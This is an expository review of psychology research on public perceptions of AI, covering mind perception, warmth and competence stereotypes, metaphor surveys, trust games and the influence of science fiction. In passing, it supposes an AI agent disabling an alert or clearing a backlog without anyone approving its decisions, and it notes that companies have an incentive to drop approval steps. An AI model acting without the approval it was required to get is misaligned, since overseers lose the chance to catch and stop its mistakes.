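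Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities that tended to be rated high in the same characters, and found two groups. Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire and joy. Agency accounted for 8% and included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought. Recognising other people's emotions also belonged mainly to agency, so a chatbot that notices a user is upset shows a capacity that people associate more with thinking than with feeling.

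Respondents rated Kismet as having some agency and almost no experience, although the description they read had, if anything, encouraged them to see more. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) includes that description, which introduces Kismet as a "sociable" robot that delivers "his own signals" through facial expressions, posture and babbling. The respondents were volunteers, 64% of them women and 78% white. Kismet was the only robot they rated, so the survey can't show how much the result depended on that particular robot.

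Like the cold machine of fiction, a machine with this profile thinks but does not feel, so it must reason without emotion. The profile does not imply that the machine is indifferent to people or obeys orders to the letter. Respondents also gave God much agency and little experience, and 70% of them were Christians, who presumably did not think God was indifferent to them. Experience also differs from warmth, which concerns good intentions. Viewers attributed strong feelings to Heider and Simmel's large triangle but thought it was a bully.

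The two dimensions were also linked to different moral judgements. When respondents chose which character would more deserve punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated strongly with agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with experience (0.22). When they chose which character would be more painful to harm, their answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and only weakly with agency (0.26). If a machine seems to think but not feel, people may therefore find it easy to blame and hard to pity.

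"Consciousness" was tied almost equally to experience (a loading of 0.71) and agency (0.69). When someone says that an AI system is conscious, they may mean that it can suffer, that it knows what it is doing, or both.

### What a short video can change

People still think of language models as much better at thinking than at feeling, even though the models can hold a conversation and Kismet could only babble. For *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues asked 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to rate the models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Capacities such as remembering and knowing things averaged 4.68. A group of mostly social and moral capacities, including pride and telling right from wrong, averaged 2.63, and a group that included hunger, fear and joy averaged 1.66.

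About three quarters of the participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, before giving their ratings. The rest saw no video. The first video presented language models as machines that predict the next word, the second as tools with many uses, and the third as companions. The companion video said that talking to a model was like talking to a close friend who truly cares about you.

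The companion video raised the average rating to 3.37, compared with 2.89 among people who saw no video. Ratings went up for thinking as well as feeling, and for capacities the video had not mentioned, such as having intentions. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference, with averages of 2.80 and 2.90.

Hearing that language models only predict words had little effect on how participants rated the models' ability to think. Those ratings averaged 4.54 among people who had just heard this in a video and 4.58 among people who saw no video. Perhaps most participants already thought of the models as machines or tools. Ratings for hunger, fear and similar states were close to the bottom of the scale without any video, so they had little room to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because the thinking ratings could have fallen a long way. Showing children how the robot Cog worked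 had equally little effect.

The companion effect is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants gave their ratings straight after watching, and Chen and colleagues did not test how long the change lasted or whether it affected how people used a chatbot. Still, companies that sell companion chatbots can repeat that kind of message every day.

### People who seem like machines

People also describe one another as cold machines. In *Dehumanization*, Haslam (2006) argues that people deny others' humanity in two ways. One is to deny them the traits thought to separate humans from animals, such as refinement, self-control and higher reasoning. This likens them to animals and goes with disgust or contempt. The other is to deny them the traits that seem central to human nature, including emotion, warmth, curiosity and a will of their own. This likens them to machines and goes with indifference.

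In an experiment by Haslam and Stephen Loughnan, participants associated businesspeople with automata and artists with animals. Haslam also cites modern medicine, whose critics complain that it treats patients efficiently and impersonally, as if they had no feelings about what was happening to them. Carlyle and Dickens made the same complaint about the people of their time.

When the factors that lead people to anthropomorphise are missing, people can also see less of a mind in other humans. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026), someone who holds all the power in a relationship has less need to understand the other person, and powerful people are more likely to treat subordinates as objects. A manager may therefore see less of a mind in an employee whose work he never has to think about than in a chatbot that keeps surprising him.

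Haslam's machine and Kismet both lack feeling, but they differ in agency. Haslam describes automata as lacking agency, meaning that they have no will of their own. Gray and colleagues use "agency" to mean capacities such as memory and planning, which a machine could have while doing only what it is told. A machine that is cold in Haslam's sense could do great harm by carrying out a bad order, but people would not expect it to switch off an alert on its own initiative.

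### An assistant called Corion

Stories about AI usually give a machine both feelings and a will of its own, so it is hard to tell which of the two people are reacting to. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. After three pilot studies with 374 people, they ran four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and finds and summarises information.

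The first experiment varied autonomy. Half of the 254 participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and act independently. When a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, Corion turned itself on and abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The other half read that Corion stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The second experiment, with 256 participants, varied sentience. Participants read either that Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards, or that it felt nothing. The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, described Corion as having autonomy, sentience, both or neither.

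Participants rated Corion's mind and then answered questions about whether AI in general might harm people, whether it deserves respect and fair treatment, and whether governments should ban certain advanced kinds. Three experiments tested each capacity.

| Reaction to AI in general | When Corion was autonomous | When Corion was sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw AI as harmful | More in all three experiments | More in one, no change in two |
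| Showed moral concern for AI | More in all three, on at least one of two measures | More in all three, on at least one of two measures |
| Supported bans on advanced AI | No change | More in one, less in one, no change in one |

Autonomy was therefore the more reliable source of fear, but its effect was small. In the first experiment it raised perceived harm by 0.28 of a standard deviation, and in the largest it accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in answers. The small effect is not very surprising, because the experiments tried to change people's opinion of AI as a whole with a few sentences about one imaginary assistant. The story was also mild, since Corion used its freedom to read about the weather. A story about an assistant that disabled an alarm might have frightened people more.

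Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, where participants read nothing about autonomy. Those who read that Corion had feelings also rated it as much more autonomous, by 1.64 standard deviations. In the later experiments, which described autonomy separately, sentience had no effect on perceived harm. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment had assumed a machine with feelings would also act autonomously. They add that the result may also have changed because they ran the third experiment after the release of ChatGPT, when the news about AI was different.

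Autonomy and sentience each increased moral concern for Corion. In the largest experiment, concern was lowest when Corion had neither, and having both did not reliably increase concern more than having one. Sympathy may therefore not depend as exclusively on the capacity to feel as the 2007 survey suggested. However, participants who read about an autonomous Corion also thought it somewhat more sentient, which may partly explain their concern.

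In all four experiments, people who saw AI as more harmful supported bans more strongly, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But making Corion autonomous increased perceived harm without increasing support for bans. Pauketat and colleagues think that beliefs about what a single AI system can do may have little influence on policy preferences.

### What people expect AI to feel

Corion's feelings were fictional, but many people expect AI systems to have real ones. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers who had published in leading journals or at leading conferences. The paper defines subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things, such as sounds, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view.

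The median researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed in 2024 at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Average estimates for 2024 were higher, at 12% among researchers and 16% among the public, because some people in each group gave much larger figures. The public gave a median chance of 25% that no such system would ever exist, compared with 10% among researchers. Only 6.2% of invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not reveal the topic, so interest in machine consciousness probably did not determine who replied.

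The two groups differed more over which jobs require feelings. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but no majority of researchers thought this about any capability on the list. Someone who shares the public's view and gets good advice about a divorce from a chatbot has to decide whether the chatbot feels something or whether the advice was not really therapy.

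The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys also measure such beliefs in representative samples of American adults. Pauketat and colleagues report that in 2021, 51% of respondents thought AI might harm them personally and 65% thought it might harm future generations. These worries had grown by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Many respondents thought sentient AI already existed or would exist before 2030.

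AIMS respondents were also more willing to ban sentient AI, with a majority in favour. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 31% of the public supported a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience and 41% opposed one. The rest took no side, so differences in question wording and answer options may partly explain the gap between the surveys.

### Fear, unease and sympathy

In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. These results seem to conflict with the later Corion experiments, in which feelings did not make AI seem more harmful. But the survey gave respondents no separate description of autonomy, so, like participants in the second Corion experiment, they may have pictured a machine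 that had feelings and also pursued its own goals. Their answer also doesn't imply the mistaken belief that an AI system has to be conscious to be dangerous, since they could think feelings would add to an existing danger.

A machine can also make people uneasy without seeming likely to hurt them. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, concluded that humanlike robots are unnerving because people perceive experience in them, rather than agency. In other research that Pauketat and colleagues cite, people found an AI system with both thought and emotion scarier than one with only one of these. If these results hold more widely, fiction's cold machine, which has only thought, should frighten people less than its resentful robot, which also has emotion, at least until people imagine the cold machine acting on its own.

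Most of this evidence depends on what people say about machines, and they may behave differently when they use one. According to the Computers Are Social Actors theory, people automatically respond to computers with the social habits they use with one another, whether or not they think the computer is alive. Someone who gives a chatbot the lowest possible score for feelings may still thank it for its help and hesitate to insult it. Studies that use stories about imaginary machines can instead overstate how readily people attribute feelings to machines, because a participant who has just read that Corion enjoyed the breeze can easily guess the expected answer when asked whether Corion has feelings.

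## Whether people now see AI as cold

Most people doubt that a chatbot feels anything, but they can still find it friendly. Friendliness is part of warmth, which concerns intentions rather than inner feelings. Warmth and competence are the two dimensions of the stereotype content model, which *Artificial Impressions* (2025) describes as a simple, long-used account of how people perceive individuals and groups.

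When people meet a newcomer, they quickly assess whether the newcomer is a friend or a foe and whether he or she could threaten them, according to *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender*. People can't see intentions, so they judge warmth by interests. Someone who gains when they gain seems warm, and a rival seems cold. They usually judge competence by status.

Judgements of warmth and competence combine into four kinds of stereotype. Groups that seem warm but not competent, such as older people, attract pity. Groups that seem competent but cold attract envy, as *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model* explains.

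If a new neighbour is a locksmith, her skill makes her intentions matter more but doesn't reveal them, and the same is true of a capable machine. The stereotype content model implies that people will not automatically see such a machine as cold, but will look for signs of whose interests it serves. An employee may find different signs in the assistant that books her dentist's appointments and the software her employer bought to replace her. *Beyond the Machine*, a review of research on anthropomorphism in AI, predicts that AI will seem most threatening when people think it extremely competent and extremely cold, but does not test this prediction.

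### Nine studies of everyday systems

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, applied the model to AI in nine studies with 3,300 online participants. They first checked whether people treat AI systems as more than tools. In three studies of 30 people each, participants saw more intentions, and more of "a mind of its own", in AI systems than in ordinary tools with similar uses. They expected to be more polite to an AI system than to a tool, but not to feel more grateful to it.

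In one study, 99 people wrote a few sentences about systems such as the voice assistant Siri, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Netflix's film recommendations. Software counted the words related to competence and warmth, which made up 10.7% and 9.4% of the average answer. Another 113 people wrote about AI in hiring, health care, education and facial recognition, and the gap was wider, with 11.5% for competence and 8.5% for warmth. Their descriptions included "fair and impartial" and "impersonal and cold". When people describe human groups, they usually mention warmth more than competence, so they may consider the two in a different order when they think about machines.

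In the sixth study, 154 people rated the systems on five-point scales.

| Type of system | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing systems | 2.66 | 3.65 |
| Recommendation systems | 2.70 | 3.27 |
| Virtual assistants | 3.11 | 3.68 |

Participants rated most systems as competent but slightly cold, just below the middle of the warmth scale. Virtual assistants scored slightly above the middle. Participants rated a system as warmer when they thought its interests matched people's, and as more competent when they thought it acted independently.

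Two experiments tested these explanations with imaginary systems. In the first, 901 participants read about an AI system designed to be rewarded either for helping a person or for pursuing something else, such as beating that person at a game. The description only changed ratings of how far the system shared people's interests from 3.15 to 3.31. Participants who saw more shared interests also rated the system as warmer. In the second, 903 participants read about a system that either acted without prompting or waited for a person's instruction. Autonomy ratings rose from 2.80 to 3.42, and participants who saw more autonomy also saw more competence.

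In the last study, 1,040 people played a game for small sums of money with real AI players. Each player received 10 tokens per round and chose how many to give away. Every token given was worth five to the other player, so both did best if both were generous, but each could gain by keeping everything. McKee and colleagues had trained some AI players to value their partner's winnings more than other AI players did. Participants read about this and rated the AI players' warmth in the first round at 2.26, 2.80 or 3.08, depending on how much the AI player valued their winnings. After two rounds, the differences were much larger. Participants gave more tokens to AI players they thought warm, but their first impressions of competence had no reliable effect on what they gave at the start.

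Some of the AI players chose as soon as the round began, and others waited until the participant clicked a button. Participants rated the ones that didn't wait as more competent (3.68 compared with 3.36), even though waiting for a click doesn't mean a player is bad at the game.

### When independence looks like skill

AI safety researchers worry about systems that act without human direction because people have fewer chances to notice and stop mistakes. Members of the public may see the same independence as a sign of ability. The manager of the insurance office, for example, could find the backlog gone on Monday and conclude that the agent had shown initiative, while an investigator would ask why nobody had approved its decisions.

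McKee and colleagues tested systems that started a task without a prompt, which is very different from disabling an alert. People can also see independence as both a sign of skill and a danger. In the experiments on the fictional assistant Corion, autonomy made AI in general seem slightly more harmful.

Still, the finding gives companies an incentive to leave out approval steps. If customers think an agent is more capable when it works unsupervised, a product with an approval step could look worse to them even though it is safer.

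### Twelve thousand metaphors

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how Americans thought about AI as chatbots spread. They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 a month, with gaps that left twelve months of data. The samples closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. Participants read that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking, then gave a metaphor by completing the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers removed answers that resembled ChatGPT's own and kept about 11,800.

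The researchers used software to group metaphors with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20, which covered about 90% of the answers. The table shows the most common groups and a few smaller ones.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 10% | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9% | Less common |
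| Assistant | 8% | More common |
| Robot | 8% | More common |
| Computer | 7% | Less common |
| Genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | No clear change |
| Teacher | 3% | More common |
| Friend | 2% | More common |
| Thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

No single idea dominated. Science-fiction robots made up about one answer in twelve, and some of those participants named the Terminator. More people compared AI to a calculator, an engine or a Swiss Army knife.

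Cheng and colleagues then scored each metaphor for human-likeness by having a language model fill in a blank. For "AI is a teacher", the model estimates how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", and how likely "it" would be. The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

human-likeness = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

A score above zero means a human pronoun is the more likely choice, as it is for a teacher. The share of metaphors that scored above zero rose by 34% over the period.

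To measure warmth they used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. They began with words that earlier research had linked to high or low warmth. They averaged the embeddings of the warm words and subtracted the average for the cold words, which gave them a direction running from cold to warm. The warmth of a metaphor is the cosine of the angle between its own embedding and that direction:

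warmth = cos(embedding of the metaphor, warm average − cold average)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Cheng and colleagues scored competence in the same way with a different set of words.

Average warmth was positive for 19 of the 20 groups of metaphors, all except the thief. Over the period, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. People whose metaphors scored as warm or competent also tended to trust AI more. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the differences in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%.

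### What the warmth score measures

The score measures the warmth of people's words, which can differ from the warmth they feel, so these results may contradict the cold stereotype less than they seem to. A participant who compared AI to a dog that can be "gentle and loving" but may suddenly bite received a positive warmth score. So did one who called it a "forever friend" because it can't get up and leave. A comparison to a detective who collects clues and solves problems scored as cold. The dog and detective comparisons don't clearly show whether the speakers thought AI meant well.

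*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* points out that embeddings come from huge amounts of text and capture ways of thinking that a whole language community shares. This makes them useful for finding attitudes that people would not admit to in a survey. But it also means that the score for "friend" depends heavily on how English speakers in general write about friends, even though one participant compared AI to a friend "you never had, but maybe never wanted".

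Opinions also varied within each group. One person in the robot group said that AI has no feelings, and one in the brain group said it works without emotions, although average warmth was positive in both groups. Respondents were asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*, so someone who chose a professor because a professor always has the answer was probably thinking of knowledge rather than kindness.

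A 41% rise may also be smaller than it sounds. An average that went from 0.10 to 0.14, for instance, would have risen by 40% and still be close to the middle of the scale. The 41% describes the change in the average score, not in the number of people who felt warmly about AI.

The upward trend in warmth is harder to dismiss, because Cheng and colleagues scored every month by the same method and could see which metaphors were behind it. People compared AI less often to computers and search engines, and more often to teachers, friends and assistants. The metaphors also became more human-like, which gives the trend some support, though not independent support, since the more human-like groups of metaphors also tended to score as warmer. The survey had different participants each month, so it can't show whether anyone warmed to AI after using it.

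### Emotionless, rigid and impersonal

Other research finds that many people describe AI as cold. In the review *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, the psychologist Julian De Freitas and his colleagues group the reasons people resist AI tools under opacity, emotionlessness, rigidity, autonomy and group membership. Emotionlessness and rigidity together resemble the cold machine of fiction. Autonomy fits less well with rigidity, since people who think a machine is inflexible are unlikely to expect it to act on its own. People may have different machines in mind, because the review covers a "vast array" of tools, as its co-author Haslam (2023) puts it in *Overcoming our psychological barriers to embracing AI*, from robots and ChatGPT to self-driving cars and recommendation systems.

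*Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* cites evidence that people perceive AI as cold and mindless, and that observers tend to see someone who chooses to work with AI instead of people as less warm. According to *A bridge, not a destination*, people who use AI for mental health support often call its replies generic, robotic and impersonal. Yet they also value AI for not judging them, and some may find it easier to admit something shameful to a listener that doesn't seem to care.

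People think of AI and robots differently. In research published in 2024, psychologists collected metaphors from 99 people and then analysed the answers of another 267. The three main ideas of AI were the unknown, assistants and machines, while those of robots were assistants, companions and tools. Companionship appeared only among the ideas about robots, which fiction often makes cold. Someone who thinks of AI as "the unknown" has not called it cold either. In terms of the stereotype content model, that person has yet to work out AI's intentions.

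People can also agree that AI lacks emotion while disagreeing about how well it thinks. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave 129 students at a Chinese university two passages on the same topic, one written by a student and the other by Wenxin Yiyan, an AI system made by the Chinese company Baidu. Nobody told the participants which was which, but at least 90% guessed correctly. About 54% rated the human passage higher for logic, and about 25% rated the AI passage higher.

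Both groups of readers agreed that AI writing lacks creativity, emotion and personal style, but they disagreed about its logic. Those who preferred the human passage overlooked clear structure in the AI one and mistook the student's fluent digressions for reasoning, while those who preferred the AI passage missed its invented evidence.

In a second survey of students at the university, opinions about AI's logical ability predicted the marks better than opinions about its efficiency, style or creativity. Cun and colleagues conclude that people judge the text by what they already believe about AI. That is plausible, but participants gave their opinions of AI and marked the passages in the same questionnaire, so disliking a passage could also have lowered their opinion of AI.

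### A partner or an opponent

If people assume that AI is cold, they should hesitate to trust it with money. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) tested trust with a game played by 400 Americans, representative in age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant received 10 tokens, worth a penny each, and could send any number to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the other player decided how much to return, so sending tokens paid off only if the other player was generous.

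Participants first read a short description of the other player, who was either a human or an AI agent. In the description, the player was either a partner who "wants what's best for you" or an opponent who "wants what's best for them", and had a skill rating of either 10 out of 10 or 1 out of 10. Samson and Zaleskiewicz expected warmth to matter more for humans and competence to matter more for AI.

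Participants sent an average of 6.31 tokens to well-meaning humans and 6.32 to well-meaning AI agents. They sent 4.85 to selfish humans but only 3.47 to selfish AI agents. Skill made less difference, and its effect was about the same for humans and AI agents. People seem willing to trust a machine as much as a person when they learn that it means well, and to punish it more when they learn that it is selfish.

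The extra distrust of selfish AI was small, accounting for about 1% of the differences in what people sent. In every version of the experiment, participants learned something about the player's intentions, so the results can't show what they would have assumed by themselves. Samson and Zaleskiewicz also used "low warmth" to mean self-interest, so a machine with no feelings could still fit their description of a partner who wants what's best for you. The researchers suggest that participants distrusted the selfish agent because people fear AI with goals of its own, and they plan to test this.

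### Twenty countries and six jobs

Coldness is also a defect only in some jobs. Americans think a doctor should be both warm and competent, but that a manager needs only competence. In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) propose that people compare the traits a job needs with the traits AI seems able to have, and become afraid when AI falls short.

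A survey of 500 people in each of 20 countries covered doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good member of each occupation should be. After watching a one-minute video about AI, they rated how far AI could have each trait "at its full potential", and then how much they feared AI in each job.

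For each job, Dong and colleagues counted the traits, out of eight, on which AI met or exceeded the requirement. If someone thought a judge's fairness should be 90 and AI could reach only 70, fairness did not count as a match. Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale. The relationship was reliable in such a large sample but very weak, explaining 0.4% of the variation in individual answers.

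The theory did much better with national averages, where the number of matches explained 40% of the differences in fear between jobs and countries. Part of that success comes from some jobs being feared more than others almost everywhere. In every country people feared AI judges most or second most, and in 17 of the 20 they feared AI journalists least or second least. When Dong and colleagues allowed for the typical level of fear about each job, the figure fell to about 15%. The theory therefore helps predict which jobs will alarm a country, but explains very little about why one person is more afraid than their neighbour.

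On their own, ratings of what AI could be like explained almost none of the differences in fear between jobs and countries. So a low opinion of AI's human qualities in a country is not enough to predict fear there, at least about these jobs. People also feared AI judges more than the theory predicted, so something besides missing traits must worry them. They may object to a machine having the power to send someone to prison, however fair the machine is.

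Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. More matches went with less fear in every country except those last three. Dong and colleagues draw no strong conclusions from this, since a few exceptions among 20 countries are likely by chance.

### Which AI, which people and which year

The cold stereotype fits best when people think of software that competes with them or makes decisions about them. Participants in the 2023 studies saw game-playing systems as competent and cold, and some used the word "cold" unprompted about systems for uses such as hiring and health care. The stereotype fits chatbots less well, because their makers can choose how friendly they sound. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, participants rated the warmest version of a language model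 2.83 points higher for warmth than the least warm version. They also rated a moderately competent version about 1.1 points warmer than an incompetent one, perhaps because a chatbot that keeps giving useless answers doesn't seem to be trying to help.

*The silicon service spectrum* (2024) analysed votes from a website where users compared the answers of two anonymous chatbots and picked the better one. Among 17 chatbots in spring 2023, the moderately competent ones had the warmest default style, while the most and least competent were cooler. Someone who used only the most competent chatbot that spring could have formed a colder impression of AI than someone who used a moderately competent one.

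Views of AI differ by gender, race and age, which a single national average doesn't show. In the metaphor survey, women and non-binary people described AI as less warm and less competent than men did, but as more human-like. Participants of colour used warmer, more competent and more human-like metaphors than white participants, and they trusted AI more. They also compared AI to a genie or a god more often, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine. Older participants trusted AI more than younger ones.

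Judging by their metaphors, Americans were more likely to see AI as cold in May 2023 than in August 2024. The trust game suggests that by 2026 this view was at most a weak default, since a single sentence about an AI agent's good intentions closed the gap with humans. Neither result shows that people had come to believe AI has feelings. They may still have thought of it as emotionless but become more willing to believe it was on their side.

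## Whether science fiction causes these beliefs

When Americans in the metaphor survey compared AI to a robot, some named the Terminator. They may have learned to fear AI from the film, or they may have worried about AI for some other reason and picked a comparison that everyone would recognise.

The claim that science fiction shapes opinion about AI can mean three things. The first is that fiction supplies the vocabulary people use to talk about AI, which anyone can check by counting references to films in those discussions. The second is that watching science fiction correlates with opinions about AI, which a survey measuring both can test. The third is that fiction changes people's opinions, which is much harder to establish. Researchers have to decide at random who sees a film, and then find that the viewers think differently from the people who did not see it.

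Films change opinions on some subjects. DW's *How watching movies can change political views* (2024) describes research on *Just Mercy* (2019), a film about a wrongly convicted man. People who watched it felt more empathy towards prisoners and were more supportive of reforming the US criminal justice system. It would be reasonable to expect a film about a murderous computer to affect opinions of AI.

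### Words from the cinema

In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% mentioned a fictional AI. The *Terminator* films came up most often, with 35 mentions, followed by *I, Robot* with 15. Fiction's share would be much larger if it included the 554 people who answered with some version of "robots", a word that comes from a play.

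About 13% of respondents described AI as a Pandora's box, a technology that escapes control or leads to disaster, and 56 people mentioned it taking over or ending the world. Only 1% of respondents mentioned both a Pandora's box and a fictional AI. Most people who mentioned a danger therefore did not name a film, although many answers were a single word and could not include both.

The images people associate with AI also include friendly machines. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020 and asked which images came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common choice was "helpful robots", with 647 people, followed by "killer robots", with 527.

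A shared image can be politically useful even if it changes no one's mind. Nader and colleagues give the example of the robot dogs that the New York police acquired from Boston Dynamics in 2020. The robots reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of the series *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. City Council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the purchase, and the contract ended in April 2021. The episode gave critics a vivid comparison, but they might well have objected to police robots without it.

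### Viewers and their opinions

Brewer and colleagues found no reliable relationship between watching science fiction and support for AI in March 2020, although frequent viewers should be less supportive if films make people afraid of AI. They measured support on a scale from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. When they interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn, science fiction viewing did not predict how their support had changed either. But the people who followed technology news most closely became more supportive than those who followed it least, by about a third of a point.

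Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch the genre. But among fans, predicted support was 1.77 for those who regularly talked about new technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news, which mostly presented AI as progress, made science fiction's menacing machines seem exaggerated, whereas conversations tended to be about those machines. These combinations explained less than 1% of the differences in support, so they are a weak basis for any theory.

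Nader and colleagues found no link between getting information about AI from entertainment and believing that AI could take over the world. They did find that this belief was linked to thinking that films, television and games portray AI realistically. The percentages below were calculated from the counts they published.

| Belief | Among people who found the portrayal realistic | Among people who found it unrealistic |
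|---|---|---|
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could carry out surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could feel affection for an AI* | 42% | 15% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI* | 83% | 64% |

*Share of those who took a side.

Nader and colleagues describe the first difference as one group being 1.3 times more likely to believe in a takeover, and report it as statistically significant. But a five-point gap between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be due to chance, so the significance presumably comes from a test that also counted people with no opinion about realism. The larger differences are in affection and optimism, and overall, people who thought screen AI was realistic liked real AI more than people who didn't.

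Self-selection could produce any of these patterns. People who are already hopeful about technology may watch *Star Trek* and follow technology news because of that hope. People who already expect machines to take over will find *The Terminator* more realistic because it matches that belief. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing people twice and allowing for their earlier attitudes. But fans may still differ from other people in some unmeasured way that also affects how their opinions change.

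Several influences on attitudes to AI could also affect what people watch. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a large survey of American adults, found that concern about AI varied with gender, experience of chatbots, trust in science, and whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation.

Films could still have an effect even without a simple correlation. A question about "science fiction" groups fans of the gentle robot in *WALL-E* with fans of *The Terminator*, so opposite effects could cancel out. Both surveys also date from 2020, when most people had no chatbot to compare with the films.

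### Killer robots by another name

Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, of using its name to scare people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this soon after the campaign began and published the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about letting machines decide whom to attack. Half read about robotic weapons in dry military language, and the other half about "lethal robots". In a second question, she described the campaign as opposing either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots".

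The wording made only a slight difference, within the survey's margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% opposed them strongly. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were using a fear that people already had. Her result counts against the idea that a frightening name creates opposition, but it is weaker evidence about whether fiction does, because a person who reads "fully autonomous weapon" can think of the Terminator without being prompted.

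Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then studied films directly in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?*, which they summarise for the website Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. The other half gave their opinion first.

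Reminding people of the films had no significant effect overall. The most devoted science fiction viewers were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if they had just answered the film questions, but other viewers did not show this pattern. When respondents explained their views in their own words, they wrote about moral principles and what could go wrong in battle, and few mentioned science fiction.

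Changing the order of the questions tests the effect of being reminded of the films, not of having seen them, because people in both halves of the sample had been watching them for years. Heavy viewers were more opposed, but they chose what to watch, so this correlation doesn't show that the films caused their opposition. Their stronger reaction to the reminder is better evidence of an effect, although comparing subgroups makes it easier to find a difference by chance. The label test may have used the same 1,000 people, so the two results may not be independent.

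Other findings from Carpenter's research fit poorly with the idea that films frightened the public. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. Soldiers presumably have better sources than films for their opinions about weapons.

### Pictures, sentences and a whole film

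*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested film images in the same March 2020 survey that Brewer and colleagues used. All 1,936 participants read a short definition of AI. One group then read a "social progress" sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that it would bring many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

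Participants also saw one of three sets of pictures, or none. One set, from films, showed a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo, and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Another showed an Amazon smart speaker and Apple's Siri logo, and the last showed two friendly-looking personal robots.

The film images by themselves had no reliable effect on support for AI, but the sentences had a small one. Average support, again from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the progress sentence and 2.41 after the Pandora's box sentence, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither average differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who read no sentence.

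Images and sentences did have a small effect in combination. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about progress and saw the everyday assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read about danger and saw the film villains. Bingaman and colleagues think a matching sentence may have helped people decide what a picture implied about AI. The half-point gap is between the highest and lowest of 16 groups, so it makes the effect look larger than it usually was.

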